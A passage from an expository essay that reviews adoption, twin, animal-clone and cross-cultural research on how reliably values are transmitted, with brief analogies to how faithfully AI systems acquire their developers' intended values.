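and so A = 2 × (r(biological) − r(adoptive)). If parents and children correlated at 0.5 in biological families and 0.3 in adoptive ones, heritability would be 0.4. The home's contribution needs one more step, because p is a correlation and not a share of variance. The share of the variance in children's values that one parent's values account for is p², which here is only 0.09.

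### Attitudes after thirty

Willoughby and colleagues (2021), in *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes*, studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were by then over 30. A long-running Minnesota study had recruited the families when the children were teenagers. The adopted children had all joined their families before age two, at an average age of under five months. Parents and children answered questions about seven attitudes, which the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research in Psychological Science* lists as political orientation, authoritarianism, egalitarianism, retribution (how far wrongdoers should suffer), religiousness, social liberalism and economic liberalism.

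For most of the seven measures, Willoughby and colleagues found that both mothers and fathers influenced their children genetically and through the environment. Genes had their largest effects on religiousness and social liberalism, while the environment that parents provided had its largest effects on political orientation and egalitarianism. The children's age matters because a teenager who agrees with her parents may only be repeating what they say, whereas most people over 30 have had a decade or more to drop opinions they held only because they lived at home.

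The ranking is hard to reconcile with the American twin data, in which the home mattered most for views on abortion, living together and gay rights. Views on these issues are central to social liberalism, yet it is one of the two attitudes for which Willoughby and colleagues found the largest genetic effects. Marriage between like-minded people may explain part of the mismatch, because it can inflate twin estimates of the home's effect. Adopted children inherit no genes from their adoptive parents, so adoption studies avoid this error. The two results may also be compatible, because an attitude can have a large genetic component and still depend a good deal on upbringing.

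Findings on egalitarianism also conflict. The German family study described earlier found that the wish for some groups to dominate others, which is close to the opposite of egalitarianism, depended heavily on individual experiences outside the home. In Minnesota, egalitarianism was one of the attitudes that parents shaped most. It seems fairly safe to conclude that parents have some lasting influence on political values, but which values they influence most is much less certain.

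### Children of twelve and voters of forty

In 2002, Abrahamson and colleagues studied younger children from families in the Colorado Adoption Project. *It's in Their Genes*, an article in the magazine *Adoptive Families*, reports that they found genes already had a significant influence on conservatism at age 12, while family values and other environmental influences also had a large effect. The article adds that the genetic influence grows as children become adults. Together with the Minnesota results, this suggests that parents' influence on political attitudes shrinks after childhood but doesn't disappear.

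Swedish records allow a more direct test, because they identify adopted people's biological parents as well as their adoptive ones. Cesarini, Johannesson and Oskarsson (2014), in *Pre-Birth Factors, Post-Birth Factors, and Voting*, used them to study who turns out at elections. Voting is an action and not a value, though a sense of duty is one reason people do it, and a record of turnout contains none of the noise of a questionnaire. In outline, their method fits an equation of the form

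child's voting = a + b × biological parents' voting + c × adoptive parents' voting.

The slope b measures the influence of factors before birth, meaning genes and conditions in the womb, and the slope c measures the influence of the home. Both were positive and about the same size. Most of the adoptees had no information about their biological parents, but at around 40 they were still more likely to vote if those parents voted. In 2022, Oskarsson and others examined three Swedish elections and found that the home had about twice as much influence as factors before birth.

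The adoptive home mattered more for people whose biological mothers didn't vote. This fits the suggestion from twin research that some people are more responsive to their surroundings than others, but there is a simpler explanation. More than four in five Swedes vote, so an upbringing that encourages voting makes little difference to someone who would have voted anyway.

Evidence from the Minnesota families is weaker. The adoptive parents' political engagement did not reliably predict whether their children voted, contacted politicians or thought it a duty to stay informed. Estimates from so few families are too noisy to rule out a real effect, and Sweden and Minnesota may differ.

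### From a correlation to a spread

A hypothetical example shows what a correlation between adoptive parents and their children means for the spread of values. Suppose a value is scored from 0 to 10, parents and children both average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and the scores of adoptive mothers and their children correlate at 0.3. The group of interest is all the adopted children whose mothers score 7.

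If mothers' and children's scores correlate at 0.3, and both have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, children whose mothers score 7 will average 5 + 0.3 × (7 − 5) = 5.6. Their variance will be (1 − 0.3²) × 4 = 3.64, so their standard deviation will be 1.9, compared with 2 for all children. About two thirds of them will score between 3.7 and 7.5. Children whose mothers hold the same view thus differ from one another 95% as much as children picked at random.

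If the mothers wanted their children to score 7 like themselves, the average child scored 1.4 points too low, which is the bias. Individual children typically scored 1.9 points away from the children's average, which is the spread. The bias would be zero for mothers who scored 5, the population's average, and it grows as the mother's score moves away from 5. Other influences on the children, including their genes, are unrelated to the mother's score, so they pull the children of parents with unusual values towards more ordinary ones.

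Adding the father changes little. If his score also correlates with the child's at 0.3, and the parents' scores correlate with each other at 0.41, the average for the Virginia couples, the two parents together account for 2 × 0.09/1.41, or 13%, of the variance. Two children whose parents had the same pair of scores would still differ, on average, 93% as much as strangers.

Upbringing can make children noticeably resemble their parents while doing little to narrow the range of people's values. Suppose the shared environment accounts for a fifth of the variance, roughly as in the twin studies of politics, and all of it comes from the parents' own views. Children's views would then correlate with their parents' combined views at √0.2, or about 0.45. Anyone who knew a few such families would notice the likeness, and could easily overestimate how much upbringing narrows the range.

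### Screened homes and matched children

*An examination of early socioeconomic status and neighborhood disadvantage* (2024) notes that adoption agencies often turn away prospective parents who lack money, good mental health or a stable marriage. If adoptive homes are rather similar as a result, a study of them can miss effects that would be obvious across a wider range of homes.

How much this matters depends on how similar the homes are, and estimates of this differ widely. The 2024 paper cites a finding that socioeconomic status varied 18% less among adoptive families than among other families, and that parents' antisocial behaviour varied only 7–8% less. Stoolmiller (1999), in *Implications of the restricted range of family environments for estimates of heritability*, put the restriction at about 67%, roughly what would result from keeping only the better half of all homes.

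Suppose the home accounts for 20% of the variance in some value across the whole population. If the variance among adoptive homes is 18% lower, the home's contribution falls from 0.20 to 0.164, while everything else still contributes 0.80. The home's share of the variance in an adoption study would then be 0.164/0.964, or 17%, which is close to the population figure. If the variance among adoptive homes is 67% lower, the home's contribution falls to 0.066 and its share to about 8%.

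The smaller restriction seems more plausible for political values. Agencies ask about income and marriage, but they probably don't reject couples over their views on property tax. Screening may well narrow the range of attitudes to divorce or drugs. The kind of equation Cesarini and colleagues used partly avoids this problem. A narrower range of homes lowers a correlation, but it need not change the slope, which measures how much more likely a child is to vote if the adoptive parents do.

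A slope estimated from ordinary homes may still be wrong for extreme ones. Very few adoption studies include parents who teach cruelty or keep their children away from outsiders, because agencies try to avoid placing children with them. Large changes of home do affect how people's lives go. *Home environment conditions during childhood and psychosocial outcomes across three generations* (2026) compares adopted Swedes with biological siblings who were not adopted. The adopted siblings, who had moved to better conditions, had fewer criminal convictions, more education and higher general intelligence, and their own children also tended to do better. These outcomes are not values, and families may not choose at random which child to give up. Still, they are a reason not to infer from a few hundred respectable homes that upbringing has little effect.

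The narrow range of adoptive homes is less of a drawback when studying learners who receive similar signals. Adopted children from similar homes are a fair sample of people raised alike, and their values still differ widely. But we can't learn from them how far very unusual training would move a learner's values.

Selective placement causes an error in the other direction. If an agency places the baby of churchgoing students with a churchgoing couple, the child may resemble the couple partly because of genes, and the study will overestimate the home's influence. The Minnesota agencies probably could do little of this matching, since many of the children came from abroad with few details about their birth families. In Sweden, the researchers could include the biological parents' voting in the equation, which removes the effect of matching on voting, but not of matching on everything related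 to it.

### Whether the signal arrives

So far the parents' values have served as a proxy for what the children were taught. But a child can hardly learn a value from her parents if she is mistaken about what they think. In *Accounting for the Child in the Transmission of Party Identification*, Ojeda and Hatemi (2015) therefore split the process into two steps. The child forms a belief about which party a parent supports, and then either adopts that party or doesn't. They used two American surveys that asked parents about their own party and asked the children, most of them adults, about their own party and their parents' party. Most of these parents and children were biologically related, so genes may account for some of the agreement, although party loyalty was the least heritable of the political traits in the twin data.

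| | Mothers, 1988 survey | Fathers, 1988 survey | Mothers, 2006–08 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child knows the parent's position and shares it | 46.5% | 45.9% | 48.8% |
| Child knows it and rejects it | 23.3% | 22.9% | 18.0% |
| Child is mistaken and adopts the mistaken position | 18.5% | 19.0% | 20.2% |
| Child is mistaken and rejects the mistaken position | 11.7% | 12.3% | 13.0% |

Between 30% and 33% of children were wrong about their parent's position, and between 31% and 35% rejected what they believed it was. Fewer than half both knew their parent's position and shared it. The usual method of correlating parents' answers with children's can't distinguish a son who follows his Republican father from one who wrongly thinks his father is a Democrat and becomes a Republican in opposition to him.

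Children who were wrong about their parents' views were nearly as likely to adopt the views they thought their parents held as children who were right. In the 1988 survey, children who knew their mother's position adopted it 67% of the time, and those who were wrong about it adopted the position they attributed to her 61% of the time. Many children who ended up far from their mothers politically believed they were following them.

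The correlations fit this account. In the 1988 survey, mothers' positions correlated at 0.70 with what their children believed those positions were, and these beliefs correlated at 0.51 with the children's own positions. If mothers influenced their children only through these beliefs, the correlation between mothers' and children's positions should be 0.70 × 0.51, or 0.36, and it was actually 0.39. When Ojeda and Hatemi included both the parent's real position and the child's belief in one model, a rise of one standard deviation in the belief made the child 15 percentage points more likely to "usually" support Democrats. The same rise in the mother's real position added one point.

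Part of this has another possible explanation. A man who has never heard his mother mention politics may assume that she votes as he does. The survey will then record him as having adopted what he believes to be her position, although she taught him nothing. Other children may correctly remember how a parent voted twenty years earlier and count as mistaken because the parent has since changed sides. Some of the 48.8% who "know and share" their mother's position would also have held it whatever she thought. In the later survey, 42% of the children were Democrats, 31% Republicans and 27% neither, and two people drawn at random from such a group would agree 35% of the time.

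Identifying a parent's party and adopting it nevertheless depend on different things, which is a good reason to keep the two steps apart. Children who had often heard adults at home talk about politics were better at identifying their mother's party, but no more likely to adopt it. About 70% said they had heard such talk once in a while or never. Children who felt that their parents listened to them, understood them and would lend them a few hundred dollars were more likely to adopt what they took to be their parents' party, but no more accurate about which party that was. A child who feels supported but rarely hears politics discussed can therefore adopt a party in the mistaken belief that it is their parents'.

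Hatemi and Ojeda repeated the analysis with 4,852 parent–child pairs from three studies. *Most parents do not successfully transmit their political values to their children* (Dolan, 2020) reports that 28% of the children misperceived their parents' position and 35% rejected what they perceived. According to *The Role of Child Perception and Motivation in Political Socialization* (2021), children whose parents had strong political convictions were more eager to be like them but no better at identifying those convictions. More educated children were no better than others at understanding their parents' loyalties and were more likely to reject them.

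Parents' positions correlated much more strongly with their children's when both parents supported the same side. The correlation was then 0.48 for each parent, compared with 0.21 for mothers and 0.09 for fathers when the parents disagreed. Even a correlation of 0.48 leaves 88% of the spread in positions among children whose parents gave them the same consistent example.

An AI developer can make its intended values much clearer than most parents make theirs, by writing them down and training on them repeatedly. If children differ from their parents partly because they never learned what their parents thought, those differences are larger than the error to expect from an AI system that has been told plainly. But a third of the children who correctly identified their mother's party in the 1988 survey did not adopt it. Telling them again would probably not have helped, since parents have little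 control over what a child finds rewarding. Similarly, an AI system that can accurately state its developers' values has completed only the first of Ojeda and Hatemi's two steps.

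## Cloned animals and the differences nobody can explain

On the American conservatism index, identical twins who grew up together were 59% as far apart as strangers. Error in the questionnaire explains part of that gap. The cause of the rest matters to Grace's argument. The twins may have received different signals, for example from different friends or teachers. But if they received the same signals and still turned out differently, the learning process itself creates some of the spread, and a developer who controlled every input to an AI system might still see its values vary from one training run to the next.

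### The search for a cause

Plomin and Daniels (1987) asked in the title of a paper, *Why are children in the same family so different from one another?* Their possible explanations included birth order, how siblings treat each other, parents who favour one child, friends and teachers, accidents and illnesses, and measurement error. They hoped to find systematic causes. The alternative, which they called a "gloomy prospect", was that siblings differ because of haphazard events, which would be a dead end for research.

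To show that an experience such as unequal parenting makes siblings different, researchers must first find that parents treat their children differently. Second, they must find that children treated differently turn out differently. Third, they must find that this holds even for children with the same genes, since parents may be responding to differences present from birth. Plomin (2024), in *Nonshared environment: Real but random*, reports that most proposed causes fail at the second or third step.

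Turkheimer and Waldron (2000), in *Nonshared environment*, reviewed 43 studies that compared measured differences in siblings' experiences with differences in how the siblings turned out. According to Turkheimer's *Three Laws of Behavior Genetics and What They Mean*, published the same year, the nonshared environment accounted for more than 50% of the variance in behaviour, but the measured differences in experience accounted for a median of less than 2%. Removing 2% of the variance would reduce the standard deviation by only about 1%.

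Error in the tests can't explain a gap that large. Even if half of the nonshared variance were error, 25% of the total would still need explaining, and the measures of experience would have to be almost pure noise to miss that much. In research on adults that Plomin cites, nonshared effects correlate at about 0.5 with those measured five years later. A passing mood or a misread question would hardly affect results five years later, so around half of the nonshared variance probably reflects lasting differences.

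Later searches did no better. Plomin describes one that followed 4,000 pairs of twins from preschool to adulthood. Parents' reports of the twins' surroundings throughout childhood predicted 0.2% of the nonshared variance in the behaviour problems that the twins themselves reported at 21. Nikstat and Riemann argue in *Differences in Parenting Behavior are Systematic Sources of the Non-shared Environment* that parenting explains some of this variance. Plomin replies that such effects are modest and disappear when one person reports on the parenting and another on the child. A parent exasperated with one twin may well describe both that twin's behaviour and their own parenting more negatively.

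Turkheimer thinks the gloomy prospect is true. Twins may live through the same divorce, and one may be relieved while the other is devastated. A list of things that happened to only one twin would leave out the divorce, even though it affected them differently. Large accidents seem to matter less than people suppose. Plomin describes interviews with pairs of identical twins in which only one twin had suffered major depression. Just one pair traced the difference to a single event, a motorcycle crash. The cause may also lie inside the body. Chemical marks on DNA help control which genes are active, and at a typical site on the genome, identical twins' marks correlate at only 0.14.

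Most of this research concerns personality, ability and mental health. Values may be easier to trace to their sources, because a friend can pass on an opinion more directly than a temperament. But human studies can't settle how much twins would differ if they had identical experiences, because no two people do.

### Fish with the same genes

The Amazon molly, a small freshwater fish, allows an experiment much closer to that one. The species is all female. A mother needs sperm from a related species to start her eggs developing, but the male contributes no DNA, so her young are clones of her and of one another. They need no parental care, so a researcher can put each in its own tank the day it is born.

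For *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions* (2017), Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf took twelve newborns from each of eight broods and divided them among three groups. Fish in one group lived alone from birth, each in a quarter of a 30-centimetre tank, behind sponge walls that let water through but blocked the view. The others spent their first 7 or 28 days in groups of four and then lived alone. When the fish were seven weeks old, the researchers put each of the 94 survivors in a shallow round arena and measured how far it swam in five minutes. They tested every fish four times, on alternate days.

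Repeating the test separates lasting differences from passing ones, which a single questionnaire can't do. Repeatability is the share of the total variance that comes from consistent differences between individuals. The rest comes from each fish swimming farther on some days than on others. If genes and surroundings fixed how active a fish is, repeatability would be close to zero. It was about 30%, even among fish that had lived alone since birth, and living with other fish early in life had no detectable effect on it.

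Bierbach and colleagues add that the clones varied about as much as Atlantic mollies, a related species with ordinary genetic differences, did in a similar test. If the comparison holds, removing all genetic differences barely reduced how much the fish varied. But the comparison is between separate experiments on two species, so it is weak evidence.

Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, then looked for when the differences appear. They photographed newborn clones every three seconds, eleven hours a day, for ten weeks, and got complete records for 26 fish. The fish already differed on the first day, when the repeatability of swimming speed from hour to hour was 0.65. Those that swam faster in the first week still tended to do so in the tenth, and the gaps between individuals widened gradually. The differences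 may have started before birth or in the few hours before each fish reached its tank.

The newest experiment complicates this. In *Born This Way*, Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026) tracked 107 clones from 13 mothers for four weeks and exposed about half of them to the smell of a predator. The table shows where the variance in two behaviours came from.

| Source of variance | Swimming speed | Time spent near a refuge |
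|---|---|---|
| Which mother the fish had | 66% | 2% |
| Lasting differences between fish, apart from the mother | 6% | 27% |
| Changes within the same fish | 28% | 71% |

The 66% estimate is based on only 13 mothers, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 89%. Still, most of the variation in swimming speed among genetically identical fish came from something siblings had in common, which a twin study would count as shared environment. The mothers were also clones that had lived in similar conditions, and a mother's speed did not predict that of her young. Gallagher and colleagues suspect the cause is hormones, nutrients or chemical marks on DNA. The two earlier experiments used seven and eight mothers and found no effect of the mother, so some of the variation attributed to individuality may have been differences between broods.

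Even in a laboratory, researchers who worked hard to make the inputs identical apparently missed an important one. Some unexplained differences between human twins may also have ordinary causes that nobody has thought to measure. But the missed input doesn't explain why the fish differed consistently in refuge use, since mothers hardly affected that behavior.

The smell of the predator made the fish swim a little more slowly and stay nearer the refuge, but it did not change how much they differed from each other in either behaviour. So a formative signal can change average behaviour without making individuals more alike. A smell that reaches every tank equally gives no reason to expect the differences between tanks to change, whenever they began, so Gallagher and colleagues seem too quick to take the unchanged variation as a sign that individuality begins before birth.

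### Forty mice in one enclosure

Fish in bare tanks have little to learn from. The best-known experiment in richer surroundings is reported in *Emergence of individuality in genetically identical mice* (2013), by Freund and colleagues, which Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* reprints with explanatory notes. Forty inbred female mice, four weeks old at the start, lived together for three months in one large enclosure. *Association between exploratory activity and social individuality in genetically identical mice* (2015), by Freund, Brandmaier and colleagues, describes a second enclosure with the same layout. It was two metres high, with five levels joined by plastic tubes, and contained nesting boxes, flower pots and other objects.

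Each mouse carried a transponder that registered at 20 antennas around the enclosure. From these records the researchers calculated its "roaming entropy", which measures how evenly it spread itself over the space. If pᵢ is the probability of finding the mouse at antenna i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

A mouse that never leaves one antenna scores zero, and a mouse that divides its time equally among all 20 gets the highest possible score.

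Over the three months, the variance between mice increased 22-fold, mostly because it was calculated from running totals. Each mouse's final total was the sum of its scores from four periods. If every mouse had kept exactly the same habits, each total would have quadrupled and the variance would have grown 16-fold without any divergence. For the variance to grow 22-fold, the spread between mice in the later periods must have been at least a fifth wider, on average, than in the first.

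How much a mouse roamed at the start did not reliably predict how fast its total grew afterwards, which is better evidence that new differences emerged. If habits had been fixed, the prediction would have been perfect. *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* (2023) also reports divergence, without using running totals. Researchers scored 38 mice separately for each of four three-week blocks, and the variance between mice still grew. Fifteen mice kept roaming at a steady level and another fifteen roamed less and less. However, *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* (Körholz, Zocher and colleagues, 2018) reports that 40 mice in an enriched enclosure varied more than 40 in standard cages in only some traits.

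The mice had less uniform lives than the fish. They came from many litters, and *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring* (2026) reports that even among inbred mice, pups' behaviour varies with the care their mothers happen to give. Unequal mothering is probably not the main explanation for the 2013 result, because it should have produced lasting differences from the start. But each mouse also lived with 39 others, so no two had the same companions.

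### How a small difference can grow

An animal's behaviour partly determines what it experiences next. Suppose one mouse is slightly bolder on its first night and climbs a tube to the upper level. Nothing bad happens, and the next night it goes farther. Its sister stays near the nesting box and learns about the mice that sleep there. After a month they have effectively lived in different environments, although nobody treated them differently. *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?* (2022) attributes the mice's individuality to the part of the environment that depends on their own actions.

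If each week's experience multiplies the difference between two animals by 1 + g, then a starting difference d₀ becomes, after n weeks,

d = d₀(1 + g)ⁿ.

With g = 0.1, the difference is 2.6 times as large after ten weeks. With g = −0.1, experience corrects a tenth of the difference each week, and about a third of the original difference remains after ten weeks.

Changes in the brain could form part of such a loop. In the 2013 experiment, mice that had roamed more widely by the end had also grown more new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. The correlation was 0.46, but it doesn't show whether the roaming or the neuron growth came first. Laskowski and colleagues suggest that active fish might get more food and so become more active still, but differences in size and growth explained almost none of the variation in swimming speed.

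The gaps could also widen without a loop. If random events change each animal a little every week and the changes add up, the variance grows in proportion to time, and after ten weeks the animals are √10, or about 3.2, times as far apart as after one. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to break the loop, for example by giving each animal experiences that did not depend on its behaviour, which none of these experiments did.

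Under both explanations, learners with the same genes and nearly the same surroundings can end up behaving differently. The first also makes it less clear what counts as a shared upbringing, because people choose friends, clubs and reading that suit them, and those choices shape them further. An AI system has less scope for this in pretraining, when its predictions don't affect which text it sees next, than in reinforcement learning, when its rewards depend on which outputs it happens to try.

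Roaming and swimming are very different from moral values. Nobody taught the fish how far to swim or minded if they swam farther, so nothing pulled an unusual fish back towards the others. A child who hits people meets resistance from parents, teachers and other children, which makes g negative in the formula, while a child with unusual opinions about property tax probably meets none. If values work this way, chance differences should shrink where a society corrects them and persist or grow where it doesn't. That would fit the near-universal agreement about killing and the wide disagreement about politics, although the agreement about killing may instead be inborn.

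## Cultures and national curricula as shared upbringing

Comparing countries can reveal the effects of what a country teaches everybody, which a twin study within that country cannot detect. Millions of people grow up in the same culture, though they rarely experience it in identical form. Governments sometimes change what every pupil learns, which is about as close as human societies come to a developer changing how an AI system is trained.

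### How much depends on the country

The variance of a value across many countries has two parts. One comes from differences between the countries' averages, and the other from differences between individuals and the average of their own country. Statisticians call the first part's share of the total the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = between-country variance / (between-country variance + within-country variance).

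The ICC is also the correlation between two people from the same country. As with twins, the typical gap between them is √(1 − ICC) times the typical gap between two people drawn at random from the whole sample.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three surveys with different questionnaires to measure how much people in the same country share values. The surveys covered students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples in 19 European countries, and representative samples in 62 countries, nearly 170,000 people in total. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries and rejected the strong claim that culture determines values. Conformity was the only value on which each culture seemed to have its own shared view.

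Questionnaires could hide real differences between countries if people judge themselves against their neighbours. A fairly obedient woman in a very obedient country might call herself average. Fischer and Schwartz tested this explanation and ruled it out.

*Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) reports that in earlier research, country explained on average 2–12% of the variance in people's values. Even at 12%, two people from the same country would typically be 94% as far apart as two people picked from the whole sample.

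The share is larger for some subjects. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, calculated it for 243 questions from the World Values Survey, in which national samples around the world answer the same questions. They found that views on religion and sexuality vary a great deal between cultures, while opinions about science and the qualities people want in children vary much less. The table gives their figures for 59 countries, with the gap between compatriots that each figure implies.

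| Subject | Share of variance between countries | Compatriots' gap, compared with any two people |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 9% | 95% |
| The economy | 13% | 93% |
| Corruption | 17% | 91% |
| Migration | 17% | 91% |
| Religion | 26% | 86% |
| Sexuality | 31% | 83% |

No single question had more variance between countries than within them. But sexual morality also had some of the largest shared-environment estimates among American twins, so both families and nations seem to pass on distinctive views about it.

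Measurement error makes these shares too small, as it does with heritability. If half of the variance in answers to a question were error, a measured share of 12% would correspond to 24% of the real variance.

The wide spread within countries is also weak evidence that people learn values inaccurately, because compatriots share far fewer formative signals than siblings do.

### Small shares and opposite laws

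Countries can explain little of the variance even though their laws and customs differ greatly. With an ICC of 10%, the standard deviation of the countries' averages is √(0.10/0.90), or one third, of the standard deviation within a country. The averages of two randomly chosen countries then typically differ by √2 × 1/3, or 0.47 within-country standard deviations.

A traveller who met a few people from each country would hardly notice that difference. But suppose both countries hold a referendum in which people vote yes if their score is above the midpoint between the two averages. If scores follow a bell curve, 59% vote yes in one country and 41% in the other, so the countries end up with opposite laws. Children in each country then grow up under a law that makes their compatriots look more united than they are.

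The countries at the extremes are much farther apart. If the averages of 60 countries followed a bell curve, the highest and lowest would be about 1.5 within-country standard deviations apart, and only about 6% of people in the lowest country would score above the average person in the highest. An ICC of 10% describes the whole set of countries, so it can be a poor guide to any particular pair.

People can also agree on an abstract value but disagree about what it requires. Hanel and colleagues cite research showing that Turks value equality as much as other Europeans do but support gender equality less. In Turkey, people who valued equality more were slightly less likely to support gender equality, while in most other European countries they were more likely to support it.

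Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which particular values matter. The behaviours they named differed between countries and varied widely within each one. In a second study, people could tell which value a behaviour expressed even when only people from another country had named that behaviour. So a Briton asked about protecting the environment might think first of recycling but readily accept a different example from Brazil. Questionnaires about "equality" or "loyalty" in the abstract will miss disagreements that appear when people have to act.

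### What most societies approve of

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, looked for similarities between nations instead of differences. People rated 56 or 57 values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 for "opposed to my principles" to 7 for "of supreme importance". Schwartz and Bardi grouped most of the values into ten types and averaged the ratings for each type within each national sample. They had representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, samples of teachers from 56 nations and samples of students from 54.

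In all three sets, benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself) ranked highest on average, followed closely by self-direction and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare), and power ranked lowest. Schwartz and Bardi correlated each nation's ten averages with those of the other nations in the same set. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the 13 general samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students.

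African samples fitted less well, with mean correlations of 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. The black African samples put conformity first and gave unusually little weight to self-direction, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. Some of these samples, including those from Nigeria and Uganda, also gave less reliable answers. But African nations agreed closely with each other (correlations of 0.92 and 0.94). Random answers would not produce that agreement, so human nature evidently doesn't lead every society to rank values in the same order.

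These correlations compare national averages, so they don't measure how much individuals agree. Averaging over 200 people removes most of their individual differences, and two countries could have identical averages even if the people within each disagreed widely. Groups can also differ when their averages are highly correlated. The teachers' and students' averages correlated at 0.93, yet the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten types.

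Schwartz and Bardi think the common order of values reflects what groups need to survive. A society whose members don't help one another will have trouble lasting, so parents everywhere encourage helpfulness. If Schwartz and Bardi are right, the order exists partly because every society teaches it and partly because it suits human temperaments.

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the related theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that seven kinds of behaviour will count as good wherever they occur: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property. They searched an archive of ethnographies for passages about morality in 60 societies, chosen to represent the world's regions, and collected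 3,460 paragraphs. Coders then recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad.

Of the 962 such observations, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed dominance. Seven other passages about the Chuuk described respecting property as good.

This is good evidence against the idea that a society can come to value anything. It is weaker evidence that all 60 societies hold all seven values, because there was evidence for only 4.4 of them in the average society. The coding rules were also lenient. A mention of "family loyalty" counted as approval of helping kin. A rule against theft counted even if it protected only members of one's own group, so a society that celebrated raids on strangers could still count as respecting property.

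The study also recorded only whether people approved of a behaviour, not how much it mattered to them. Curry and colleagues found 18 other passages in which the seven values conflicted, half of them between helping one's family and helping one's group. Two societies that both approve of family loyalty and fairness can still disagree about whether an official should give her cousin a job, which is loyal to her family but unfair to everybody else.

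### Where moral judgements differ

Most people in industrialised countries think that breaking a neighbour's window by accident is less bad than breaking it on purpose. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested how general this is in eight small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers, herders and small farmers, and in two Western ones. Participants judged stories about wrongs such as theft, battery and poisoning a well. The societies differed substantially in how much intentions and mitigating circumstances affected these judgements.

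In *Cultural variation in the mitigation of moral judgments*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier describes a study in which people on the island of Yasawa in Fiji judged a series of wrongs equally harshly whether or not they were intentional. The anthropologist Dan Sperber writes in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* that the study has many serious theoretical and methodological weaknesses.

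Other research on Yasawa gives the finding some support. According to the review *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, McNamara and colleagues found that indigenous Fijians there judged accidental harms more severely than Indo-Fijians or North Americans did. But drawing attention to a character's thoughts affected the islanders more than the other groups. The islanders can evidently consider intentions but may not do so by default. Culture seems to have influenced which facts they attend to, and a questionnaire that measures only how much people value fairness or kindness would miss that.

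Research on children suggests how such differences develop. House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020), in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, studied sharing in eight societies. Adults' willingness to share when it left them with less depended on what others in their society thought was right. Across these societies, children became more responsive to new norms in middle childhood, and at about the same age their sharing began to differ between societies.

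Differences that arise because children learn their own society's norm are not learning errors, so they do not help estimate the errors Grace is interested in.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) has by far the largest sample of moral judgements. Visitors to a website decided whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash, making about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. People generally preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old.

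The countries fell into three broad clusters. One, which included many Asian countries, had a weaker preference for sparing the young. Another, which included much of Latin America, had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. The clusters mostly shared the same preferences but differed in how strongly they held them. However, visitors to the site chose to take part, and many were young, educated men. Such people may resemble each other across borders more than their compatriots do, so countries may differ more than these results suggest.

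### Countries that are growing apart

National values grew further apart on 27 of the 40 questions that Jackson and Medvedev (2024) studied in *Worldwide divergence of values*, though one might expect television, trade and the internet to bring them together. The data came from the World Values Survey and covered 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Jackson and Medvedev put the answers to each question on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far apart countries were in each survey wave by the standard deviation of their averages.

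The average rise was small, about 0.004 per wave, but attitudes to personal freedom diverged much more. The standard deviation between countries grew by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% for euthanasia and by 42% for whether children should learn obedience. For homosexuality, this means the variance between countries grew almost sixfold. If countries had accounted for 5% of the total variance at the start, and the variance within them had not changed, they would have accounted for 23% at the end.

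Some of this growth may come from a change in which countries took part. Jackson and Medvedev compared pairs of countries, using 11 countries in the first wave and 52 in the last. They therefore repeated their overall analysis on 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Values in those countries diverged after the 1990s, but not significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s, so the divergence seems to be real but to have slowed.

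Values in two countries can change in the same direction and still grow further apart. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong, and homosexuality became more acceptable in both. Its average acceptability rating rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.30. Some countries moved in opposite directions on obedience. The share of Australians who called it an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18%, while the share of Pakistanis who did rose from 32% to 49%.

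Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend in how much people's values differ within a country. Values became more alike in some countries and less alike in others. Sharing the same national media, schools and laws for decades therefore doesn't reliably make people's values more alike, even when the country's average values change a lot.

They also found that countries whose citizens agree more with each other differ more from the rest of the world. Sweden and Norway have a broad consensus in favour of allowing divorce and abortion, while China and Ghana have a consensus around other values. Part of this pattern may be arithmetic. If a proportion m of a population answers yes to a yes-or-no question, the variance is m(1 − m), which is 0.25 when half say yes and 0.09 when 90% do. As a country's average approaches the end of a scale, its measured spread has to shrink, even if nothing has made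 people's underlying views more alike.

### A new curriculum in China

National averages change for many reasons at once, so they can't isolate the effect of teaching. A Chinese school reform comes closer because provinces introduced the new senior high school curriculum at different times between 2004 and 2010. Government documents set out how the curriculum should change students' views, and publishers rewrote the politics textbooks accordingly.

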